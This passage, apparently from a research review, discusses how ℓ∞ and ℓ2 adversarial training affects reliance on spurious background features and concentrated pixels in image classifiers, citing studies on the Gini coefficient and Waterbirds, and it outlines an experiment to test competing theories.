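Wang and colleagues tested their predictions only on synthetic two-dimensional data, using linear classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training gave results similar to the simplified procedure there. They leave real images to future work because separability is hard to measure in them. Their theoretical plots use a budget of ε = 0.01, which is very small compared with cluster positions between 0.5 and 3. Every feature in those plots has a variance of 1, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. The calculation above suggests that size relative to ε determines which feature loses more of its signal,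 but the plots cannot show whether size or separability is responsible.

### Reliance on a few pixels

The formula for the ℓ∞ attacker's effect contains a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave a model relying on a few useful features, with the weights on the rest set to zero. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in l∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, found something similar in deep networks. After ℓ∞ training, a few pixels dominated the prediction, and the effect grew with the attacker's budget. Covering those pixels or adding noise to them easily fooled the networks.

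Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, repeated the test with ResNet-18s. They measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which approaches 1 when a few pixels account for nearly everything. ℓ∞ training raised it from 0.544 to 0.933 on ImageNet-100, but only from 0.530 to 0.666 on the much smaller images of CIFAR-100. The weakness to noise and covering appeared only on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network withstood both better than the standard one, so a network with higher concentration is not always more fragile.

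The proposed remedy adds a term to the loss that makes the network's input gradients point in the same direction as those of a standard network. On ImageNet-100, it cut the error rate when noise was added to the important pixels from around 70% to around 10%. At its strongest setting, it lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.694 and raised clean accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 33.3% to 31.2%.

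A network that concentrates on a few pixels may be using either the object or the background. If those pixels lie on the bird, the network may ignore misleading surroundings, but if they lie on the water, it has little other evidence to use when the water is missing.

### What an experiment on photographs has to vary

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to train whole networks adversarially on biased photographs and change one factor at a time:

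- The strength of the bias should range from no correlation to a perfect one. This is easy with pasted backgrounds, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) already uses a version of Waterbirds in which every background matches.
- The visibility of the background cue should vary relative to ε, for example by reducing its contrast.
- The difficulty of the core feature should vary separately, from birds that differ in outline to species that differ only in fine markings.
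- Each network should be trained with no attacker, an ℓ2 attacker and an ℓ∞ attacker, at several budgets.

No direct measure of separability exists for photographs, but *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) suggests using prediction depth instead. This is the layer at which a network's answer settles, which happens early when the answer relies on easy features. The paper also shows why testing one architecture isn't enough, since a white patch in the corner of handwritten digits misled a network sensitive to position but not one that processed each image patch separately.

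The comparison also needs standard networks with the same clean accuracy as the robust ones, perhaps obtained by stopping their training early. Otherwise, a wider gap between groups could be due to lower overall accuracy rather than adversarial training. The comparison should report accuracy for every group, with and without an attack, averaged over several runs because results for a group with 56 training images will be noisy.

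The most informative case is ℓ∞ training with a background that is easier to see than the bird but matches it only about 70% of the time. The theory of Moayeri and colleagues, which considers only scale, predicts that the network will rely more on the background once the perturbation budget is large enough, while the analysis by Wang and colleagues predicts that it will rely on the background less.
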